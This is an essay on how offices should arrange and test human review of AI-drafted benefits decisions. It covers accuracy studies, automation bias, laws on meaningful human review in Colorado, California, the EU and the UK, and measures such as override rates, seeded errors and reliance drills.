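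The model's advantage can be large. In one comparison described by Medical Economics, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In Everett's trial, the model alone did at least as well as the physicians who used it. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of an article in JAMA, raises the possibility that physicians' supervision sometimes lowers accuracy. Medical bodies have taken the opposite position. The American College of Physicians, for example, holds that AI should support physicians' judgement, not replace it.

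The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is the most direct test of who should decide. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and GPT-4o supplied a probability for each. People were right 68.9% of the time on their own and 72.3% when they saw the probability, while following GPT-4o every time would have given 73.3%. The best policy was right 74.9% of the time. It used the model's answer when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and sent the uncertain statements to people along with the probability. Hiding the probability from them lowered accuracy only to 74.7%, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the statements between the model and people.

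They then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. The model alone was right on 86.4% of statements, people who saw its estimate would reach 83.0%, and the best division would reach 86.7%. The share of statements worth sending to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%. Nobody reran the experiment with Sol, so the estimates assume that people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The model's true accuracy may be higher than 86.4%, since 12 of 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous answer keys.

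Professionals were no better at using advice. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the 227 participating radiologists but did not help them on average. Its predictions helped when it was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. The researchers calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

In a similar comparison from software, the programmer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands, while its automated check would have blocked 89% of the same commands. We can conclude little from that figure without knowing how often the check also blocks safe commands.

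### What the person is there for

One reply is that somebody has to answer for the decision, and a model can't explain a refusal, admit a mistake and face consequences as a caseworker can. This is a serious reason to have a responsible person, but a weak reason to make a caseworker sign letters she has no time to check. The office would have someone to blame, but nobody would have considered the applicant's case. A manager who chose the model, set its limits and has to publish its error rate might be more accountable than the caseworker.

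Unfamiliar cases are a better reason to keep people involved. The 10% error rate was measured on past files. If the rules change in April, or hospitals start sending a new form, the model may make errors that no one could predict from its record. People also have information that the model never received, such as the clinical history that helped the radiologists in Agarwal's study. A caseworker who phones the applicant's daughter has the same advantage, but one who only reads the model's draft does not. But people can't be relied on to notice when a system is failing, as the heart-sound trial showed.

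Sending only uncertain cases to people doesn't solve this, since a model can be confident and wrong. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes rules that automate as much as possible while capping the error rate among answers released without an expert. An office still needs experts to evaluate enough of the model's answers before it can set such a rule, and the paper derives the minimum number. Because the cap applies to the average, errors can still be concentrated in a small group of applicants.

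If the model decides and a person hears appeals, the person has a dispute to settle and so a reason to look closely, which may produce a better review than approving a thousand drafts. But appeals help only the people who make them. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal its denials. If the same share of wrongly refused applicants appealed, 95 of every 100 wrong refusals would stand even if every appeal succeeded. An office that relies on appeals would have to make them very easy and tell each applicant which facts the decision rested on, such as "Your need began in May", so that the applicant could dispute them.

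These replies justify keeping people who read files properly, talk to applicants and can reverse a decision, but not a reviewer who fails the condition *mc* > (1 − *m*)*f*. If the office wants her to keep making the decisions, it has to give her enough time and evidence to do so, and accept that this may make decisions somewhat less accurate where the model is better.

### Matching the arrangement to the task

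*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) assigns the AI an autonomous, assistive or adversarial role according to the task's risk and complexity. In the adversarial role, the AI challenges the person. For casework, four features seem more useful because an office can check each one. When they favour different arrangements, reversibility should usually count most. Wrong awards and wrong refusals differ in how easily they can be reversed, so the care-allowance office could let the model draft awards and use it as a second reader for refusals. The office would have to sort the files by something other than the model's answer; otherwise the caseworker would know that answer before she started.

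The table is a starting point drawn from the arithmetic and the studies above, and no trial has tested it as a whole.

| Arrangement | Volume | How visible errors are | Reversibility | Relative skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Low | The deciding facts are often outside the file | Hard to undo | Person clearly better |
| Draft-then-approve | High, with mostly routine cases | A reader can see them in the draft or check them quickly | Easy to undo before harm occurs | Model better, and the reviewer meets the condition for approval |
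| First opinion | Moderate, since the person reads each file | The model's page references make them quick to check | Fairly easy to undo | Model somewhat better, and the person can recognise its mistakes |
| Second reader | Low, or high where two people already read each case | Hidden until someone compares two independent answers | Hard to undo | Similar skill, different mistakes |
| Flagging-only | High | The model can point to a specific conflict in the file | Hard to undo, but the check runs before the decision takes effect | Person errs often enough for most flags to be right |
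| Model decides, people audit and hear appeals | Very high | Later outcomes or audits reveal them | Easy to undo, with simple appeals | Model clearly better, on familiar cases |

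## What the law counts as real human review

Several legal systems impose extra duties when a machine makes a decision, such as telling the applicant about the machine or offering a human appeal. Whether a decision counts as the machine's depends on what the human reviewer contributed, and a signature is seldom enough to show that the reviewer made it. The care-allowance office would have to show how its caseworker reached a refusal, and some workflows leave much better evidence of that than others.

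### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and public benefits. It covers technology whose output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. The definition includes systems that only guide or assist, so calling a model an assistant doesn't exempt it.

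The Act also defines meaningful human review. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and must not default to the system's output. She also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

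A caseworker who only reads the model's refusal letter and signs it fails this test, because that letter isn't primary evidence. It's less clear whether she passes if she also opens the doctor's letter and confirms the May date, since she has considered some primary evidence but not the nurse's report, which was also available. Whether she broke the ban on defaulting to the model's output is the hardest part to prove, because when the drafts are good, a careful reviewer and one who signs everything will make nearly the same decisions.

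The Act gives people the right to ask for this review after an adverse decision, but doesn't require one before every refusal. The organisation has to provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The man whose daughter dresses him would get a proper review only if he asked for one after being refused.

Colorado's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text, which was not yet final in early December. If a system produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person, and the organisation reviews it before or during the decision, the state presumes that it materially influenced the decision. The organisation can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker:

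- independently analysed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and the expertise to conduct her own review
- made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In one example in the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees an AI score for each. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but evidence of the review would probably rebut it. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

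The presumption determines whether the Act covers the tool, not whether the decision was right or fair. An organisation that can't rebut it must explain the model's role to a rejected applicant within 30 days, confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days. AI may not assist in that review, so the organisation needs someone who can still decide a case from the file alone. This could be a problem if its staff have only approved drafts for three years.

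The presumption fits the evidence on anchoring, since a score can influence a manager even if she rejects it, but the rebuttal fits less well. A caseworker who reads the model's refusal and then studies the whole file can show independent analysis, even though the refusal may have shaped how she read the nurse's note. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) had offered two options in August. Under the first, an organisation could point to a judgement the decision-maker recorded before the output was available. The second depended on whether she had analysed substantial other information. The evidence Staney quotes from the adopted rules is closer to the second option.

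### Gaps and objections

Colorado's Act excludes tools that people use "solely" to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review. An office might argue that the exclusion covers draft-then-approve. That argument seems weak when the model writes a refusal before anyone has decided, because the letter then recommends an outcome as well as wording it. It is much stronger for a model that only summarises the file. A summary that leaves out page 31 could decide the man's case without the Act applying.

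The Act also would not cover much of the activity in the medical studies. It largely exempts hospitals, doctors and health insurers that already come under federal health-privacy law, except when they act as employers. It lists public benefits, but it applies to "a person doing business in Colorado", which describes a contractor better than a government office.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and an organisation usually has 60 days to fix a violation first. According to Staney, a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has also paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. It may therefore be some time before anyone tests what counts as defaulting to the output.

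Business groups objected to the rules before they were adopted. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that at a hearing in October, companies from technology, banking and other industries warned that the rules might conflict with existing laws and left little time to prepare. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the state should narrow the presumption, allow twelve months for compliance and publish an estimate of the costs. The attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement.

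On the other side, the privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, called for records of what human reviewers had considered. The Act requires organisations to keep compliance records for at least three years, but its examples are software versions, changelogs and notes on changes made to reduce risk. An office could keep all of these without any evidence that a caseworker had opened a file.

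### California's lower bar for human involvement

California's rules on automated decisions apply from the same day, but they cover a system only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to read and use the output, examines it along with anything else relevant to the case, and has the power to decide differently as a result.

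If a hiring manager interviews the candidates and also looks at their scores, the system probably falls outside California's rules. Colorado's Act covers the same arrangement by default, unless the employer produces evidence that it shouldn't. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) complained about this difference and asked Colorado to tighten its definition of material influence.

Rubber-stamping still doesn't count as human review under California's test. A manager with full authority who reads only the recommendation hasn't analysed the other relevant information, so the business must give applicants the protections required for automated decisions. These include advance notice and, with some exceptions, either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The rules would not apply to the care-allowance office, since they cover only businesses above certain thresholds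 and do not cover public benefits.

### A score that decides in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that are based on explicit consent, necessary for a contract, or authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. Taken literally, "solely" would let an organisation avoid the rule by having someone click a button to approve each decision.

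In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to someone else. A bank had refused someone a loan after a poor credit score from the German company SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. It also reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

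The judgment concerned a credit score, but the same reasoning could apply to a language model's proposed refusal if the caseworker almost always follows it. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the caseworker is simply deferring to the model, though, because the model may usually be right.

Courts can also examine the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers Uber had removed from its platform over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had made the decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge those employees had. An office that did review a decision could still lose a similar case if it kept no evidence about the review.

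The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act permits more automated decisions than before, if people can learn about them, respond, contest them and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which make up much of a care-allowance file.

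In guidance on AI that predates this Act, the UK regulator, the ICO, said reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it against all the available information. If reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. This is a better test than the agreement rate alone, because a reviewer who routinely agrees with a good model can still pass it if she has evidence of her assessment.

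### The EU AI Act and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act regulates the design of high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Providers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits.

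Awareness is a modest goal, since training and instructions did not prevent automation bias in the research that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to read a file, though the Act sets no minimum time.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The Act has no two-person rule for benefits decisions, so one caseworker is enough.

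The model's position in the workflow can affect whether the Act classifies the system as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that only improve the result of a finished human activity or do preparatory work, if they pose no significant risk. A model that checks a completed decision is more likely to qualify than one that writes the decision. But the exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and a model that evaluates a person's health and need for care is probably profiling them.

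### Whether a clinician could check the basis

US medical law tests the software rather than the reviewer. Some software that advises clinicians isn't regulated as a medical device if it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exception, however good its explanations are.

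The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this test in guidance it revised in January 2026. Developers should tell clinicians what the software is for, what data it uses, how it works, how well it performed in tests, and whether any of the patient's information is missing. Software for urgent decisions generally fails the test because the clinician would have no time to check its output.

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated a single specific recommendation as a reason to regulate the software as a medical device, partly out of concern about automation bias. The revised guidance is more lenient when only one option is clinically appropriate. Spitzer's experiment gives some support for this change, because radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses followed wrong advice more often than those who saw one.

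Meeting the FDA's test shows that a clinician could check the advice, but it doesn't show that she does. A benefits office could use the same standard when buying a model, for example by requiring a page reference for every fact, but it would need other evidence that its reviewers check the advice.

### How jurors blame radiologists

The order of reading may also affect who wins a negligence case. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University gave mock jurors a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. About three quarters of the jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result available, compared with just over half when the radiologist had read it once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards.

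The radiologist missed the same bleed and the patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so the jurors apparently gave credit for the extra care. Trials of the two orders have found no clear gain in accuracy from committing to a judgment first, so this arrangement might protect a hospital legally more than it helps its patients medically. The jurors read a short description and gave individual verdicts, whereas a real jury would hear experts from both sides and deliberate.

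An earlier experiment by the same group shows how a record can count against the reviewer. Jurors were harsher on a radiologist who missed something the AI had found than on one whose AI had missed it too. They were less harsh when told how often the AI raised false alarms. Without figures on how often the model is wrong, ignoring a single warning will look worse than it was, so an office that stores every disagreement should keep those figures too.

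### The evidence each arrangement leaves

| Arrangement | What the record shows without extra work | Main weakness as evidence of review |
|---|---|---|
| Draft-then-approve | The draft, any edits, and the time of approval | A careful approval and a careless one can look identical |
| First opinion | The caseworker's own decision and reasons | She wrote both after seeing the model's answer |
| Second reader | Her answer before the model's, and any change afterwards | The first answer may have been hasty |
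| Flagging-only | Her decision before the check, any flags, and her response | Software may overwrite the earlier version |

Draft-then-approve carries the most legal risk under all these regimes except the FDA's, which assesses the software. In Colorado, the refusal would trigger the presumption, and the caseworker's signature would not rebut it. In California, Europe and the UK, the office would have to show that she considered more than the draft. It could still do this by requiring her to record the earliest date of daily help, and the page where she found it, before she can approve the letter.

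When the model gives the first opinion, the same presumption applies in Colorado, but the reviewer has to read the file and write reasons, which gives the office more evidence that she reviewed the case. The office can't tell from those reasons what she would have decided without the model. If they repeat the model's wording, a court may conclude that she adopted its view.

When the model is the second reader, the file contains a dated human answer that the model cannot have influenced, as long as the software locks the answer and the file holds no trace of the model's view. This is the strongest record of independent judgement that any of the four placements routinely produces. Colorado's presumption can still apply, because someone reviews the model's recommendation during the decision if the human reader can revise her answer or a colleague settles the disagreement. The locked answer and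 the page supporting it then help to rebut the presumption.

A tool that only flags problems can leave nearly as good a record, but only if the software saves the officer's work before the first check. Penda's tool checked notes as soon as an officer left a field, so an office copying that design would need to store each version. If no flag appears, the officer has arguably seen no recommendation, though a lawyer could call a green tick a classification of the case.

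The same record can also embarrass the office. Suppose the caseworker writes "January, page 31", sees the model's refusal and changes her answer to May. The applicant's lawyer could then prove that she had found the right date and abandoned it. A legal department might therefore prefer not to keep first answers, but the office would then lose its best evidence in the cases where she kept her answer, and the applicant would be less likely to find out what went wrong.

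For each refusal, the office should keep the model's version and output, the time the caseworker first saw that output, her own answer and page references, and the reason for any later change. Colorado's three years is a sensible minimum. The EU AI Act requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's logs for only six months. Recording which pages she opened would also help, though a log can show only that page 31 was on her screen, not that she read the nurse's sentence.

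## How to test whether a reviewer judges independently

The override rate, the share of the model's outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects, is the easiest figure to take from a review log, but by itself it doesn't show whether the reviewer judges independently. A manager can't infer rubber-stamping from a low rate or independent thought from a higher one.

Suppose the model is right 95% of the time and a caseworker reviews 1,000 of its drafts. She catches 40 of the 50 wrong ones (80%) and wrongly overrides 19 of the 950 right ones (2%), so she overrides 5.9% of all drafts. A colleague has the same override rate, but he rejects 59 drafts at random without opening any files. Only about three of those drafts will be wrong. If every catch leads to a right decision, 29 wrong decisions go out after her review and 103 after his, compared with 50 with no review.

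A very low override rate may also mean that the reviewer doesn't feel free to object. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019 to decide how much support they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser there could have considered every case carefully and still never overridden the system.

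One rate for the whole office can also hide a difference in how reviewers handle each outcome. The ICO gives the example of a hiring manager who weighs the successful candidate's profile and responses but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. The care-allowance office should therefore calculate every measure separately for refusals and awards.

### What each measure requires

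To tell the two reviewers apart, the office has to know which drafts were wrong. The catch rate (*c*) and false-override rate (*f*) are then 80% and 2% for the caseworker, and 5.9% and 5.9% for her colleague. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for how people pick out signals from noise, combines the two rates into a measure of how well someone can tell wrong drafts from right ones. This measure, called sensitivity, is

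*d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The caseworker's sensitivity is 0.84 − (−2.05), or about 2.9, and her colleague's is zero. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same framework to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

Sensitivity is separate from how readily someone objects. If the caseworker became more suspicious without getting better at telling right drafts from wrong ones, she might catch 90% of the wrong drafts and override 5.3% of the right ones. Her *d′* would still be 2.9, but wrong decisions would rise from 29 to about 56, because most drafts are right. A change in how readily she objects doesn't prove deference. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) models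 a person who sensibly needs less evidence to report a problem after an alarm than after silence.

Other measures need the person's first answer. For decisions about amounts, the weight of advice is

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

In an earlier example, the caseworker would have awarded twenty hours of care, but she awarded fourteen after seeing the model's proposal of twelve. She moved six of the eight hours towards the model's figure, so the weight she gave the advice was 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The office can calculate this only if she recorded her own figure before she saw the model's. Even then, it won't know whether moving was a mistake until someone establishes how many hours the applicant needed.

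Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use both the first answer and the truth. They set aside the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell from those whether she relied on it. The remaining cases give two rates:

- relative AI reliance: of the cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she ended up right
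- relative self-reliance: of the cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she ended up right.

In the earlier calculation for the second reader, the caseworker corrected 66 of the 110 files that only she had got wrong, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. She kept her answer on 48 of the 60 files that only the model had got wrong, so her relative self-reliance is 80%. The model was wrong on 100 files in total, which makes her catch rate 48%. She had made the same mistake on 40 of those files before she saw the model's answer, and she switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one on 12. An office that looked only at the catch rate would greatly overestimate how much she deferred to the model.

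| Measure | Needs a recorded first answer | Needs known truth |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | No | No |
| Catch rate, false-override rate and *d′* | No | Yes |
| Weight of advice | Yes | No |
| Switch fraction (share of initial disagreements in which she adopts the model's answer) | Yes | No |
| Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | Yes | Yes |

(The switch fraction is from *Knowing About Knowing* (2023).)

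These scales have no established normal score for professionals. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of those experiments used novices. They also warn against using trust surveys instead of measuring reliance, because people can report high trust in a system just because it agrees with them.

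Averaging results for right and wrong advice is also risky. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. A manager who saw only the combined score might have thought explanations helped people catch errors.

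### Planting known errors

Real errors are rare and often stay hidden, so the quickest way to get cases with known answers is to plant errors. Schwaninger and Wales trace this idea, which predates airport screening, to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection. Airports now use it on a very large scale through threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and learns immediately whether the item was a projection. If it was, she examines the bag again without it.

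Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Scores on planted images therefore help predict how well a screener detects real items, but they overstate the detection rate, since screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests and a larger share of the planted images.

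A seeded error in the care-allowance office could work like this:

1. Two experienced caseworkers settle the right outcome of a file without seeing any model output.
2. Someone hides one document, such as the nurse's report on page 31, from the model but leaves it in the caseworker's copy. The model then writes its usual fluent refusal.
3. The software blocks the letter from leaving the office and puts the draft in her queue at a random time.
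4. She reviews it, and the software records what she does.
5. The office withdraws the draft, tells her about it, and issues the right decision.

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), Hunter, Moulange and colleagues propose a similar exercise, in which they would either edit the model's answers by hand or instruct it to mislead. In their example, a small OpenAI model given such an instruction wrongly answered a medical exam question that it normally got right. Hiding a document seems better for casework, because it reproduces the way the model goes wrong by itself. The paper is a proposal and only sketches a trial, with at least 150 or so medical students, to find out whether drills reduce over-reliance.

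Planted errors can easily be too obvious. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to plant 100 errors in scientific papers, ten in each. AI reviewers found the first set so easily that the test was useless. Planting good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, for example removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) adds two precautions. It includes a clean copy of each paper to count false alarms, and it spreads twelve errors of varying severity over three other copies so that no copy has suspiciously many. Both projects tested AI, but the same precautions apply to people.

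The clean copies matter because a reviewer can pass a seeding test by rejecting everything. Airport software recorded how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of the rejected bags had genuine faults, such as oversized bottles of liquid, so Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false-alarm rate. The office needs plenty of drafts that it knows to be right, as well as drafts that it knows to be wrong. If a caseworker wrongly rejects none of 30 right drafts, her true false-override rate could still be nearly 10%.

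A seeding programme also fails if nobody collects the results. GAO, the US government's audit office, followed up on missing projection data from American airports. The agency in charge issued new procedures in October 2016, and its report for that month still identified airports that had sent none.

### How many seeds are enough

Suppose a caseworker catches 21 of 30 seeded errors, or 70%. If *p* is the share she caught and *n* the number of seeds, an approximate 95% interval for her true catch rate is

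[*p* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)] / (1 + 3.84/*n*).

This gives a range of about 52% to 83%. With 30 seeds, the office can't tell whether she misses one error in six or almost half.

It can still show whether her review reduces errors at all. If the model is wrong on 5% of files and her false-override rate is 2%, review reduces errors only if her catch rate is above 38%, as calculated earlier. Even the lower end of her interval is above that, so her review almost certainly helps, provided the seeds are about as hard to find as the model's real errors.

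Comparing two people takes far more seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each of them needs approximately

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

seeds, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their true catch rates.

| True catch rates of the two reviewers | Seeds needed for each |
|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | 20 |
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 60% and 80% | 79 |
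| 70% and 80% | 291 |

Hunter and colleagues suggest planting an error in one of every thousand emails. At that rate, a caseworker who reads 15 files a day would take about nine years to see 30 planted errors. At the 2.9% rate that Buser's airport aimed for, she would see 30 in about 14 weeks, but 291 would take around three years.

The airport data show the same problem. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, took 125 projections per screener on average. Reaching 0.8, which they recommend before a score has consequences for anyone, took 214, and 0.9 took 481. The number of projections needed grew over the four years because most screeners came to score near the maximum, which left little to distinguish them. They may have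 improved or become familiar with the images.

An office with ten caseworkers should therefore pool its seeds and mostly report results for the whole office. If the caseworkers catch 210 of 300, the interval narrows to roughly 65–75%, though in practice it would be somewhat wider because errors by the same person tend to be alike. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers used only one seed per tester, which measures the group well but provides almost no information about any individual.

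### What can go wrong with seeds

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate a sample of 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible artefact, showed an unrealistic scene, or both. A projected item might pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on a small purse where anyone would see it. Screeners could then learn to look for bad projections instead of weapons. A seeded letter could have similar signs, such as a date in an unusual format, a missing page link, or a creation time outside the model's normal running hours. A simple check is to show staff a mixture of old seeds and the model's real errors and see whether they can tell them apart.

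Even realistic planted errors can teach people to look only for planted errors. If every one is a wrong starting date, the caseworker will check the starting date and miss bank statements that belong to someone else. Immediate feedback can add to this problem. Buser and colleagues note that a screener who meets threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system shows it contains no projection. Airports use covert tests partly for this reason. The equivalent in a benefits office is an invented applicant whose papers arrive through the ordinary post. The ICO's audit toolkit *Human review* lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option.

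Seeding also makes errors more common, and people find common targets more easily than rare ones. If 1% of the model's drafts are wrong and the office plants errors in another 3%, the caseworker's queue contains four times as many errors. Her catch rate may fall if the seeding stops.

The worst outcome is that a seeded refusal reaches a real person. The software itself has to block the letter from being sent, since a colleague who promises to retrieve it may be off sick. Someone should also test the block before the first seed is used. Hunter and colleagues, in their example of doctors' emails, would prevent the doctors from sending anything during a drill and let them suspend drills when a message is urgent. They would never run a live drill in nuclear command and control. A benefits office should at least keep seeds away from cases close to a deadline, because the applicant waits while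 the caseworker works on a false draft.

Staff should know that seeds exist, roughly how common they are, and who will see the results. Buser's screeners knew about the monitoring. Telling people makes them somewhat more careful, but if the seeding is permanent, they will work that way on ordinary days too. Hunter and colleagues worry that employees may become anxious if they feel someone could trick them at any moment, or may overcorrect and start rejecting good advice. They recommend a debriefing after each drill. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, but 30 seeds per person are too few for the care-allowance office to justify doing the same.

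### Taking the advice away

An advice-free sample shows how a caseworker decides without the model. The software picks, say, one file in fifty at random, and she decides it from the documents alone. The model also processes the file, but nobody sees its answer until she has finished.

The office can then compare how often she agrees with the model when she sees its output and when she doesn't. With the earlier figures for 1,000 decisions, she would agree with the model on 83% of files if she worked alone, but she accepts 94% of its drafts when she reviews them. The 11-point gap is the effect of seeing the draft, and the office can measure it without knowing the right answers. With 200 files in each group, the margin of error on the gap is about six points either way.

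The gap measures influence, which can be good or bad, and someone has to establish the correct outcomes to find out which. In that example, the drafts cut her errors from 150 to 78, so most of the influence was helpful. The sample also provides her unaided error rate and the share of mistakes she and the model have in common, which the office needs before it can compare arrangements.

Each file takes perhaps 20 minutes, so 200 take about 67 hours, although she would have done some of that work anyway. She can spoil the test by asking a chatbot on her phone. She may also spoil it unintentionally by taking extra care because she can see there is no draft, which would make her unaided work look better than it is.

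### Right and wrong advice at random

A simulation with closed files can show directly how wrong advice affects a caseworker's judgement. A panel first establishes the right outcome of 60 files. Each caseworker then gets 20 files with a right draft, 20 with a wrong draft and 20 with no draft, assigned at random. Across the office, every file appears in all three versions, so differences in difficulty even out. The files with no draft provide the comparison that Qazi's trial lacked.

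This design measures the catch rate, the false-override rate and the caseworker's unaided accuracy in one exercise, without any risk of harm to applicants. At 20 minutes a file, it takes each caseworker 20 hours, plus the panel's time. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) places tests of this type at the opposite end of a range from simple checklists and warns that they require substantial expertise in running studies with people. A checklist would take much less effort, but it would confirm only that the caseworker has an override button.

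In a simulation, the reviewer knows she is being tested, so she can pass by checking every page for three days and then go back to approving drafts after a glance. The office can make the simulation more like her normal work by giving her the usual number of files per day and letting the phone ring, but it will still learn more about what she can do than about what she normally does.

### Having someone else decide the case again

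In a blind re-review, a second caseworker decides a finished case from the file without seeing the model's output or the first decision. This shows how often real decisions are wrong, including errors of a kind that nobody thought to plant in a test.

Re-reading is a slow way to measure a catch rate, however. In the opening example, the good reviewer approved 941 drafts, of which ten were wrong, so re-reading 100 of them would turn up about one error on average. The office should sample both the drafts she approved and the cases where she overrode the model. The overrides are fewer and look more interesting, but the errors she missed are all among the approved drafts.

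An office can't rely on complaints and appeals to measure what share of errors a reviewer catches. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies record whether they found each defect in AI-generated work during review or later. An office could do the same, but its count would leave out the defects nobody finds. If a caseworker catches 12 errors and appeals reveal three more, she seems to have caught 80%, but the true figure is 60% if another five never came to light.

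The second caseworker can also be wrong, and two competent people sometimes disagree about the same file, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the first caseworker was careless. To find out how much disagreement is normal, the office can have two people re-read some of the files independently. The first caseworker can also pass without judging anything, because the model was right. A re-review can't reveal mistakes that the whole office shares.

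### Time and pages opened

Logs are easy to collect, and they can prove that a review did not happen. A caseworker who approved a refusal in nine seconds, or who never opened the page with the nurse's note, can't have weighed that note. But a caseworker who opens every page and waits before approving can produce the same log as one who read the file carefully.

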